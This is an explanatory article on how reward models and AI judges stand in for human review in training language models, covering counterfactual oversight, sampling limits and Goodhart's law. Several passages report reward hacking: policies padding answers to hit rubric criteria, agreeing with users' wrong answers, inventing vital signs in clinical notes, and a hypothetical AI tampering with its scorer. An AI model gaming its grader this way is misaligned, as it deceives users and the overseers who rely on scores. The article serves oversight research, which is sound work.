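# Whether human judgment built into reward models and AI judges substitutes for humans seeing outputs

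## How does human judgment get into the graders that score AI training?

Amortized oversight means training an AI system on scores from an automatic grader fitted to human judgment, instead of having people read the system's outputs. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude depend on it because one training run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, and paying people to score them all would cost too much. People disagree about whether the grader does the job that human readers would have done.

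*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post about a ChatGPT update that it withdrew, describes the training method, reinforcement learning. The developer gives a language model a prompt, and the model writes responses. A grader, meaning any automatic system that scores responses, rates each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each of its attempts at a task an episode. Some developers add a penalty that limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but the score determines the direction in which it moves.

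Some researchers fear that an AI pushed hard toward a stated goal will reach it in a perverse way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. A simple formula for the task will often produce behavior that scores well but that nobody wanted. A common reply is that people would notice if, for example, the robot swept the plates onto the floor, and the developers would fix the formula. Broken plates are a conspicuous defect, a fault that a person seeing the output would object to without being told what to look for. A slightly wrong drug dose in a page of sound medical advice is not conspicuous to most readers. Because people see very few episodes, the reply holds only if the grader gives low scores where a person would have objected, and keeps doing so after training has changed what the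 policy produces.

A short program can grade arithmetic by comparing the answer with a known one, or grade code by running it. No such test exists for a letter of condolence or an answer to a question about chest pain. Graders for these tasks get their standards from people in one of three ways: comparisons they make between outputs, criteria they write, or the large body of human writing on which language models first train.

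### Comparing outputs

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to score in full. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a separate network to predict the choices. The policy then trained using those predictions as its reward. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. The clips were on-policy, meaning they came from the policy at its current stage of training, so what people saw changed as its behavior changed.

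The predicting network is a reward model: a model trained on human comparisons of outputs to predict which output people would prefer. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out. Each output A gets a score r_A, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88%. To build the reward model, developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, then train it on pairs for which they know the human choice. Training reduces −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the output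 the person chose. This loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The trained model returns a score for any text, including kinds of text that no rater compared.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this at OpenAI to GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with 70%. So on outputs like those in its training data, it predicted a rater's choice about as well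 as a second rater would have.

Most of those outputs came from earlier models trained only to imitate answers that people wrote. A smaller share came from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 episodes without any human labels. The raters had read between 132,000 and 297,000 outputs (33,000 prompts with four to nine outputs each), about as many as the run went on to produce, but mostly from a different model.

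The raters' instructions also shaped what the reward model learned. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluation. The labeling screen had yes/no boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

### Writing criteria

Instead of collecting preferences, a developer can describe in words what a good output is and have a language model, called an AI judge, apply the description. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) distinguishes a reward model, which is a scoring network fitted to preference pairs, from an AI judge, which is a language model with a prompt.

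*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harm with around ten principles written in plain language. For each of a set of harmful prompts, the policy produced two responses, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted one of the principles. Those choices became the training data for a reward model. People still labeled responses for helpfulness. Human judgment about harm therefore came from a short text written before the responses existed, and it reached the score through two models, the one that compared responses and the reward model.

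Developers now often use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria against which the judge checks an output. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has rubrics by physicians. Each item, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it, carries a criterion and a positive or negative point value. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a training score with

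score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Take an invented rubric for the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and three possible answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
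| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Names another painkiller to ask about | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Answers B and C tie, although only B contains the warning. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summed rubrics partly for this reason. A criterion missing from the rubric can do more damage than a tie. An answer that met all three criteria and then told the user to swallow the whole packet would score 1.0, because the rubric doesn't mention overdoses.

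There are two partial remedies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that allows negative weights, so that an answer earns points for avoiding a listed fault, though somebody still has to list the fault. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This lets the judge mark an answer down for something outside the list, and it gave their best results.

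People are now paid to write grading criteria. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who took a job with the data company Mercor after AI had automated much of her field. She joined several hundred people who made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours. She based her criteria on her own answers, and the policy eventually trained on them might not have existed yet.

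Sometimes no person writes the criteria either. For their two training sets, of roughly 20,000 prompts each, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write seven to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. In a smaller comparison, they trained policies on different kinds of rubric and tested them on HealthBench. Policies trained on AI-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for AI-written rubrics without reference answers. In this comparison, AI could turn a good answer into usable criteria, and having that answer added about four points. The gaps are modest, and an AI judge did the scoring.

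People write the rubric, but much of what it requires in practice depends on the AI judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on the same answers and criteria. GPT-OSS-120B matched the majority on 92% of the criteria. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In about one in five science checks, it credited an answer with meeting a criterion that the majority said was not met. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five different judges, and the choice of judge alone made the final scores vary substantially.

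Automated grading is appealing because it is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts, a fifth of them held back for validation, with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. Judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or about a tenth of a cent for each of some 12,800 graded answers.

### Standards already in the text

An AI judge can apply a criterion such as "the answer is respectful" only because it has already learned something about what people consider respectful. It learned this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, by predicting a very large amount of mostly human writing. The people who wrote that text were writing for other people, and almost none of them were thinking about grading. They saw no outputs from the model being graded.

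Researchers can test how much of a standard this process preserves. Bai and colleagues gave language models 438 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was more helpful, honest and harmless. The largest models, when they reasoned step by step before answering, did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a reward model with no human labels. They started with pairs of answers that had no verdicts, then searched for a set of verdicts that didn't contradict each other and that let the pretrained model predict each verdict from the others. Their example uses two pairs of opposing claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Consistency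 allows at most one claim from each pair to be accepted. Among the remaining sets, the one that favors honesty and correct code has the verdicts that are easiest to predict from one another, given how people write about harm.

They used a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs in this way, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained an assistant against that reward model for 250,000 episodes. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and code. But another reward model gave the scores, so the experiment shows agreement between graders and doesn't show how human readers would have judged the two assistants.

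The same paper also tested the method on an invented preference, under which any poem that mentions the sun beats any poem that does not. The method did no better than chance at picking the better poem. Pretraining text can supply widely shared standards, but an unusual requirement has to come from the person who holds it.

Developers also choose, sometimes unintentionally, which of the shared standards they draw on. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a grader for images and text that learned to score a caption from the web above a deliberately damaged copy. The researchers used human labels only to decide which layer of the pretrained model to read from. The choice of damage set the grader's standard. Two versions that learned from different halves of the damaged captions differed by 6.4 points at judging made-up content, even though they tied on the standard benchmark.

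### Rating, writing and reading

People who say that humans are "in the loop" may mean that someone rated outputs, wrote criteria, or read training episodes. Katya wrote criteria for a rubric project, and when it ended she took a job scoring conversations between a chatbot and real users for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Someone rating a finished output can react to anything in it, including a fault nobody had thought of, while someone writing a criterion has to think of the fault beforehand.

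Reading an episode means looking at what the policy did during the training run, while its behavior is still forming. The people who rated clips in the 2017 experiments did this, since their clips came from the policy in training. The contractors who ranked outputs for OpenAI in 2022 mostly did not, and writing principles or rubrics does not involve reading episodes.

People also look at outputs after a training run ends. OpenAI describes "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend significant time talking to each new model before launch, and it has used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. A user who clicks has seen one answer to their own question from a released model. Staff testers see more answers, know what the company wants, and may well notice an obvious defect. By then the model has finished training on the grader's scores, and their objection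 can delay the launch or send the model back for more training.

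## What is the case that a grader can stand in for a human viewer?

The contractors who ranked outputs for OpenAI in 2022 mostly read the work of earlier models, so the reward model had to extend their judgments to a policy whose outputs they had hardly seen. Paul Christiano proposes a way around this in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the website Arbital. He imagines an AI system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that rarely comes up heads, 0.001% of the time in his example. If it does, a person receives the relevant context and gives a verdict, possibly long after the decision. Otherwise the system asks nobody. Either way, the system acts on a predictor's estimate of what the person would say if the coin had come up heads.

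Under what Christiano calls counterfactual oversight, people review a small random share of cases and a predictor of their verdicts handles the rest. He was writing about systems that act in the world, but the scheme also applies to AI training. The policy produces an output, the grader predicts a person's verdict on it and turns the prediction into a score, and a random draw decides whether a person reads the episode.

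Christiano prefers predicting a person's judgment to writing down a rule because rules miss things. A system with the rule "buy any asset whose price should rise by tomorrow" may buy one that a court has frozen, or make a purchase that breaks the law. Someone who reviews the purchase can object on grounds that nobody listed beforehand, and the predictor can learn to expect such objections. Reviewers might also spend an hour on a case that the predictor settled in a second, so the predictor learns to match a considered judgment.

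The reviewer doesn't have to see every kind of mistake either. Christiano notes that someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect the speaker to object to any plan that involves dropping them. A capable predictor has already learned a lot about people, so it needs few direct verdicts. He concedes that regular consultation may be the only way to get good predictions from a weak one.

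### Drawing the sample after the output exists

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares his scheme with the usual way of building a predictor, which is to collect labeled examples, train on them and then deploy the result. The usual method can fail when the world changes and the old examples become less relevant, or when the examples contain a coincidence. For example, if the more careful answers in the training data also happened to be longer, a reward model might learn to reward length.

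Under counterfactual oversight, the policy writes its output and the grader scores it before anyone draws the sample. Neither can tell which outputs a person will read. A tax office gets the same benefit when it picks returns to audit after everyone has filed. Let q be the probability that a person reviews any given output x. Because the coin flip ignores what x contains, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | reviewed) = P(reviewed | x) × P(x) / P(reviewed) = q × P(x) / q = P(x)

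The outputs people review therefore have the same distribution as all the outputs. If the grader misjudges 2% of everything the policy writes, it will on average misjudge 2% of what reviewers read, and the developer can measure the error there. This is what Christiano means by a formal guarantee that training data and test data do not noticeably differ. ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry no such guarantee, because users choose which answers to rate.

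Christiano concludes that if the predictor is good, any failure means that either it mispredicted the person's verdict or the person would have approved the same output. A poor predictor will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught, but because it lacks knowledge, not because it has a different goal.

Christiano made a stronger claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who quotes it in his reply (Yudkowsky 2015). Christiano argued that if the human overseers behave sensibly, a catastrophe requires either a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or a system that would have failed catastrophically with real humans in the loop. This is probably the best argument for trusting graders to catch conspicuous defects. Predicting that people dislike broken plates takes no fine judgment, and a grader that scored plates on the floor highly would be making a mistake about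 people's preferences that almost no person would make.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that Christiano's scheme is a special case of Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle", an AI that only answers questions and learns from randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer. Armstrong's design deals with predictions that make themselves true, such as a bank-run forecast that leads customers to withdraw their money.

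Dai restates the design as three features:

- The oracle learns by supervised training, meaning that its score is the distance between its prediction and a label, and the oracle has no influence on how the label comes about.
- It never stops learning.
- A random draw decides which episodes it learns from.

For a grader, the condition about labels means that reviewers should give their verdicts without seeing the grader's score. Otherwise they may lean toward it, making the grader's errors look like correct predictions.

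Dai also lists problems the design leaves unsolved. A predictor that keeps learning will eventually adjust to new kinds of input, but it may perform very badly in the meantime. A predictor that can only approximate a person might end up predicting someone humanlike with different values. Training may also produce a model that pursues something other than accurate prediction, which researchers call an inner alignment failure. Finally, the predictor might answer to suit future labels if it predicts that a hostile agent will take control of them, or that it is in a simulation whose operators will change them. Both scenarios require a predictor that reasons about where its labels come from. It is hard to imagine a scoring network that outputs a single number doing this, but it is less clear whether an AI judge built on a strong language model could.

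Dai at first held that supervised training also rules out reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. The researcher Alex Turner objected in the comments that a capable AI could interfere with the physical machine that does the scoring. Dai came to agree that a model seeking accuracy and a model seeking a low recorded error would behave identically in all episodes without tampering, so training alone could not distinguish them.

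Dai's supervised training applies to the predictor, but in amortized oversight the predictor then scores a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy can hack the predictor's score even if the predictor is honest.

### Five premises

The case for letting a grader stand in for a human viewer needs all of the following to be true:

1. People who saw a perverse output would judge it bad.
2. Their past verdicts or written criteria settle how they would judge new outputs.
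3. The grader learns this standard and extends it to the policy's outputs.
4. The grader stays accurate while the policy trains against it.
5. A low score does the work that the person's reaction would have done.

For conspicuous defects, premise 1 is true by definition. The argument doesn't help with faults that people miss, such as the wrong drug dose in a page of good advice, except by giving reviewers more time to find them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar premise in outlining how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe. Two AI systems debate whether the assistant's work is correct, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training continues after release. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training but not its systematic ones, so the developer has to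 show that the human judges have little systematic error and that the simulation adds little of its own. They think getting good human input will be among the hardest parts, and they do not believe anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano raises a difficulty for premise 2, that past verdicts settle new cases. He imagines ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red". The person, who can see the balls, is astonished at such a stupid mistake, yet the prediction was reasonable given the nine earlier verdicts. Random review would eventually correct the AI if the reviewed cases kept including barrels like the tenth, but it would not have helped with the tenth barrel itself.

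The evidence for premise 3, that the grader learns the standard, is fairly good on familiar material. OpenAI's 2022 reward model predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have. Yudkowsky worries about objections that come up rarely. Suppose reviewers would raise an important objection in one round of review out of 100. The best guess for any single round is that they won't raise it, which is right 99% of the time. A predictor that always gives its best guess would therefore never raise the objection, while real reviewers would have a 63% chance of raising it at least once in 100 independent rounds. Reward models have a milder version of this problem, because a fault that one rater in 100 notices can change the share of raters who prefer the answer by only about one percentage point.

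Counterfactual oversight supports premise 4, that the grader stays accurate, by having reviewers label new outputs as the policy changes. Training still makes this premise harder to satisfy, because it rewards the policy for any output that the grader overrates.

Premise 5, that a low score substitutes for a person's reaction, gets less attention than the others. Many training algorithms compare each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, the developers had a model try each of a set of research questions eight times. It got 15.5% of the questions wrong every time, and the developers dropped those because eight identical scores give the algorithm nothing to learn from. Likewise, if eight perverse attempts at a task share a defect and get the same low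 score, the policy doesn't change, even though the grader judged each one correctly. A person who read the eight attempts would probably ask what was wrong with the task.

People can also change the grader. When the *Rufus-Air* developers tried rubrics with around ten criteria per prompt, some of them optional, the policy learned to write long, redundant answers that touched on as many criteria as possible. The scores rewarded this padding, so they could not have led to a fix. The developers now put only necessary conditions in the rubric, and answers have become shorter.

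### How much a small sample can show

Random selection gives reviewers a fair sample of the policy's outputs, but the sample may be too small to contain the outputs that matter. At Christiano's illustrative review rate of 0.001%, a training run of ten million episodes would yield 100 reviews. A defect that appears in one episode in 10,000 would occur about 1,000 times in the run, but the chance that any reviewer sees it even once would be about 1% (100 × 1/10,000).

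| How often the defect appears | Times in ten million episodes | Expected among 100 reviews | Chance that a reviewer sees it | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 30,000 |

If all 100 reviews find nothing, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of episodes have a serious defect, so nearly 300,000 episodes could still have one.

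Delay is also a problem. Suppose the policy learns a trick that the grader scores highly, and the trick spreads to a tenth of its outputs. At the 0.001% review rate, a reviewer sees it about once per million episodes, and the grader keeps rewarding it in the meantime.

Christiano offered the figure as an example for a case in which one person oversees thousands of machines that make decisions all day. In a run the size of OpenAI's in 2022, with 256,000 episodes, that rate would produce two or three reviews. Higher rates are feasible. OpenAI's contractors read at least 132,000 outputs. If those had been drawn at random from ten million episodes, the contractors could have expected to see the one-in-10,000 defect at least 13 times.

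A defender can reply that the grader doesn't need to have seen a defect to mark it down, just as Christiano's listener doesn't need to have seen a box dropped. This may well be true of broken plates, but the random sample can't confirm it for defects too rare to appear in the sample. For those, the argument depends on the grader's ability to generalize, and the formal guarantee adds nothing.

Christiano's later post *Low stakes alignment* (2021) describes the conditions under which retraining on new cases is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the average over a long period counts. Let T be the number of decisions, k the number that pass before retraining can take effect, and ρ the most that a single decision can cost. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as its developers want, to grow no faster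 than

ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision proportional to ρk/√T, so making a hundred times as many decisions cuts the average loss to a tenth. Christiano can prove such a bound only for a simpler class of learning problems, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks. His argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is, which a grader is supposed to supply.

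Most individual training episodes are low-stakes. A bad letter of condolence that nobody receives does no harm, but damage occurs when training on the scores leads the policy to write such letters. How far this goes before anyone notices depends on k, which is larger when review is rare. The argument from averages no longer applies once a system makes decisions where a handful of errors could be disastrous, as Buhl and colleagues say of their own proposal.

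### What developers do instead

Published training recipes mostly resemble the collect, train and deploy sequence that Christiano wanted to improve on. NVIDIA trained the grader for its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on existing human preference data, including votes from a public site where users compare chatbots, and on synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) then used the same data and much the same recipe to train a grader for a different policy. Those voters could not have been judging the new policy's outputs, so their votes are not a random sample of human judgments on them. This weakens premise 3, that the grader extends people's standard to what the policy writes, because the developer has no fair sample on which to check it.

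*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses a language model as a grader, which reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. The paper cites several studies in which graders of this kind handled unfamiliar material better than Bradley–Terry reward models did. If that holds up, a better grader makes up for some of what the old labels lack.

Leaving the grader unchanged during a run weakens premise 4, that the grader stays accurate while the policy trains against it. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a fixed signal, trained on static data, whose blind spots the policy exploits. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also objects that the grader learns from old data while the policy keeps changing. It proposes updating the grader on the policy's new outputs without further human labels, which keeps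 the grader current but leaves out the person whose verdict it is supposed to predict. Developers are also using graders for longer stretches, which gives the policy more time to find their weaknesses. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used its grader throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate final stage.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching for outputs that score unusually high but have weak support from independent checks. This is sensible, but unlike random review, it finds only the problems those checks can detect.

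Premise 2 is the doubtful one when AI writes the rubrics, because the criteria meant to settle new cases no longer come from people. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which includes experiments on medical questions, language models both generated the rubric's dimensions and judged the answers. The *Rufus-Air* developers started from simple instructions that people had written, such as length limits. A language model combined these into harder ones and wrote the code that checks them. For conversations, a model played the user, and a model judged whatever code could not check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader learned from the median of the scores that several leading AI models gave each answer. The median removes one model's odd mistakes but keeps any mistake that most of them share.

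*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with grading images, checks its rubrics against human preferences. For each pair of outputs with a known preference, a model writes five candidate rubrics, and a separate check discards or revises any that fail to pick the preferred output. The paper calls this a weak safeguard, which seems right, because a rubric can pick the right output for a bad reason and the check covers only pairs that somebody has already compared.

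Cost may not rule out something closer to Christiano's design. One stage of the *Rufus-Air* recipe used 256 prompts, 16 answers to each and 90 steps, or about 369,000 graded answers. Reviewing a random 1% would mean reading about 3,700 answers, a small fraction of what OpenAI's contractors read in 2022. Reviewers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a defect that appears in one in 1,200 answers.

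## Why would training push an AI toward a grader's mistakes?

The main objection to amortized oversight is that a grader won't stay accurate once the policy trains against it. Some outputs score highly because they are good and others because the grader is wrong about them, and training makes both more common. High-scoring outputs therefore include a disproportionate number that a careful person would score badly.

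Underestimates do less damage than overestimates. Suppose a grader scores letters of condolence from 0 to 10 and wrongly gives 2 to good letters that mention how the person died. Training discourages those letters, but the policy still writes other letters that the grader scores correctly. If the grader instead gives 9 to a letter that repeats "I am so sorry" in every line, training leads the policy to write more letters like it. An overestimate is harmless if other letters still score higher. A terrible letter that deserves 0 and gets 4 will not spread while ordinary letters get 6.

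Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use a simple mathematical model to show how training can push an AI toward a grader's mistakes. They rank a policy's outputs by true quality and suppose the grader puts some in the wrong order. If it ranks the best 40% exactly backwards, heavy training pushes the policy toward outputs at the 60th percentile, because those get the top scores. If it ranks the worst 40% backwards, heavy training still leads to the best outputs. A grader that orders only the top 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one once training has moved the policy a moderate distance from where it started.

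### Picking the best of many

The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The policy writes n outputs for one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let q be the share of outputs that are overestimates. Assume that the outputs are independent of one another and that every overestimate outscores every output the grader judges correctly. The chance that one output is not an overestimate is 1 − q, and the chance that none of the n outputs is an overestimate is (1 − q)^n, so

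P(an overestimate wins) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If one letter in 10,000 repeats its apology in every line, the chance of choosing such a letter with the same grader is about 1% when n is 100, 10% when n is 1,000 and 63% when n is 10,000. Underestimates have no comparable effect. If the grader wrongly gives low scores to half of all good letters, picking the best of 10,000 is roughly the same as picking the best of 5,000.

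The result depends heavily on the assumption that overestimated letters outscore all others. Suppose the repetitive letter outscores only 99% of ordinary letters. In a batch of 100, it would have a 37% chance of beating the other 99, but in a batch of 1,000 it would almost certainly lose to a letter that was scored accurately. More selection makes things worse only if the grader's overestimates are higher than the scores it gives to the best letters.

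### Training with a penalty

The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point is usually the KL divergence, which is the average, over the outputs the policy now writes, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). Here π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model writes output x, and π(x) is the probability that the trained policy does. Training then maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence

where β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't bring any gain. This holds only if r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) is the same for every output, where r(x) is the grader's score. Solving for π(x) gives the formula that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive:

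π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two types of output, so if one type scores Δ points higher than the other,

odds after training = odds before training × exp(Δ/β)

Suppose ordinary letters get 6, repetitive letters get 9 and β is 0.3, so Δ/β is 10. The odds of a repetitive letter start at 1 to 9,999. Training multiplies them by exp(10), or about 22,000, which brings them to 2.2 to 1. About 69% of the trained policy's letters will be repetitive.

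| Δ/β | Share after training, if 1 in 10,000 before | Share after training, if 1 in 1,000,000 before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 77% |

Rarity gives little protection because the multiplier grows exponentially with Δ/β. Making the overestimate 100 times rarer raises the Δ/β at which it takes over by only about 4.6.

The calculation assumes that all ordinary outputs get the same score, that the policy can produce any mix of outputs and that training runs until it reaches the optimum. Real training is messier and stops earlier. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, the average score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. But dropping the penalty would not help. They show that the best policy without one writes only the highest-scoring output, even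 if that score is an overestimate.

### Accuracy before and after training

In the example, the grader correctly judges 99.99% of the starting policy's letters but misjudges 69% of the trained policy's. A developer who checked the grader on 1,000 ordinary letters before training would have a 90% chance of finding no errors. High accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't limit how often the grader will be wrong after training.

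Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, applied the same formula to a real language model. A user asked the model trivia questions while expressing belief in a wrong answer, and an AI judge that the researchers had told to reward agreement with the user scored the responses. Optimizing against the judge raised the share of questions the model got wrong from 3.1% to 37.7%. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the result exactly without training anything. Because they built the flaw into the judge on purpose, the figure shows how much a flaw can grow, not how common such flaws are.

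In their other experiment, the researchers actually trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, using an AI judge's scores for how complete the notes were. The judge's rubric rewarded recording vital signs such as blood pressure, so the judge overrated notes with invented ones. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after, even though the researchers had revised the rubric beforehand based on eight of the untrained model's notes. A stronger AI model, not a physician, identified the invented vital signs.

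Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) generalize the result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They use the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has a low average error on its training data but gives its highest score to a bad policy. Let ε be the average error a developer will accept. If a bad policy's outputs make up less than ε of the training data, a reward model exists that passes the developer's test and still ranks that policy first. Its errors all fall on those rare outputs, where they hardly affect the average. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, although the outputs then have to be even rarer.

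Fluri's post of the same title gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. People can write a harmful answer in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and some of these styles will hardly appear in the training data. Better data can't always solve this, because if there are 100 styles of harmful answer that don't overlap, at least one must make up no more than 1% of any dataset. The grader could misjudge every answer in that style and still have an average error of only about 1%.

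Fluri and colleagues prove that such reward models exist, but they don't prove that ordinary training produces them. They note that neural networks usually do better than the worst case. A reward model that has seen many refusals may well give the version with the emojis a low score, just as a person would. But by their theorem, a developer can't establish this from the average error alone.

### Goodhart's law

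Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing a high value also selects for noise that raised it. The highest-scoring of eight letters is probably good, but probably not as good as its score suggests. This happens with any imperfect measure, and it is fairly mild. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the case where quality and error both follow bell curves. If quality and error are unrelated and quality has twice the variance of error, about two-thirds of a very high score reflects real quality. The developer still gains by choosing the highest score.

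Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions in which the relationship between a measure and its goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The repetitive letter could arise in the same way. In the letters that raters compared, an apology usually went with warmth, so the reward model learned to favor apologies, but none of those letters contained a dozen apologies.

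In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the example of a reward model that has learned to favor length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but a policy can make its answers longer without making them more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In AI training, the agent would be a policy that manipulates the grader on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied, which were far less capable than current ones, were not capable enough to do this, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

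### When the grader's errors are extreme

The best-of-n calculation did not settle whether the grader's errors can reach higher values than real quality does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the answer depends on how often very large errors occur. Extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as personal wealth, and practically never occur in a light-tailed one, such as adult height. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

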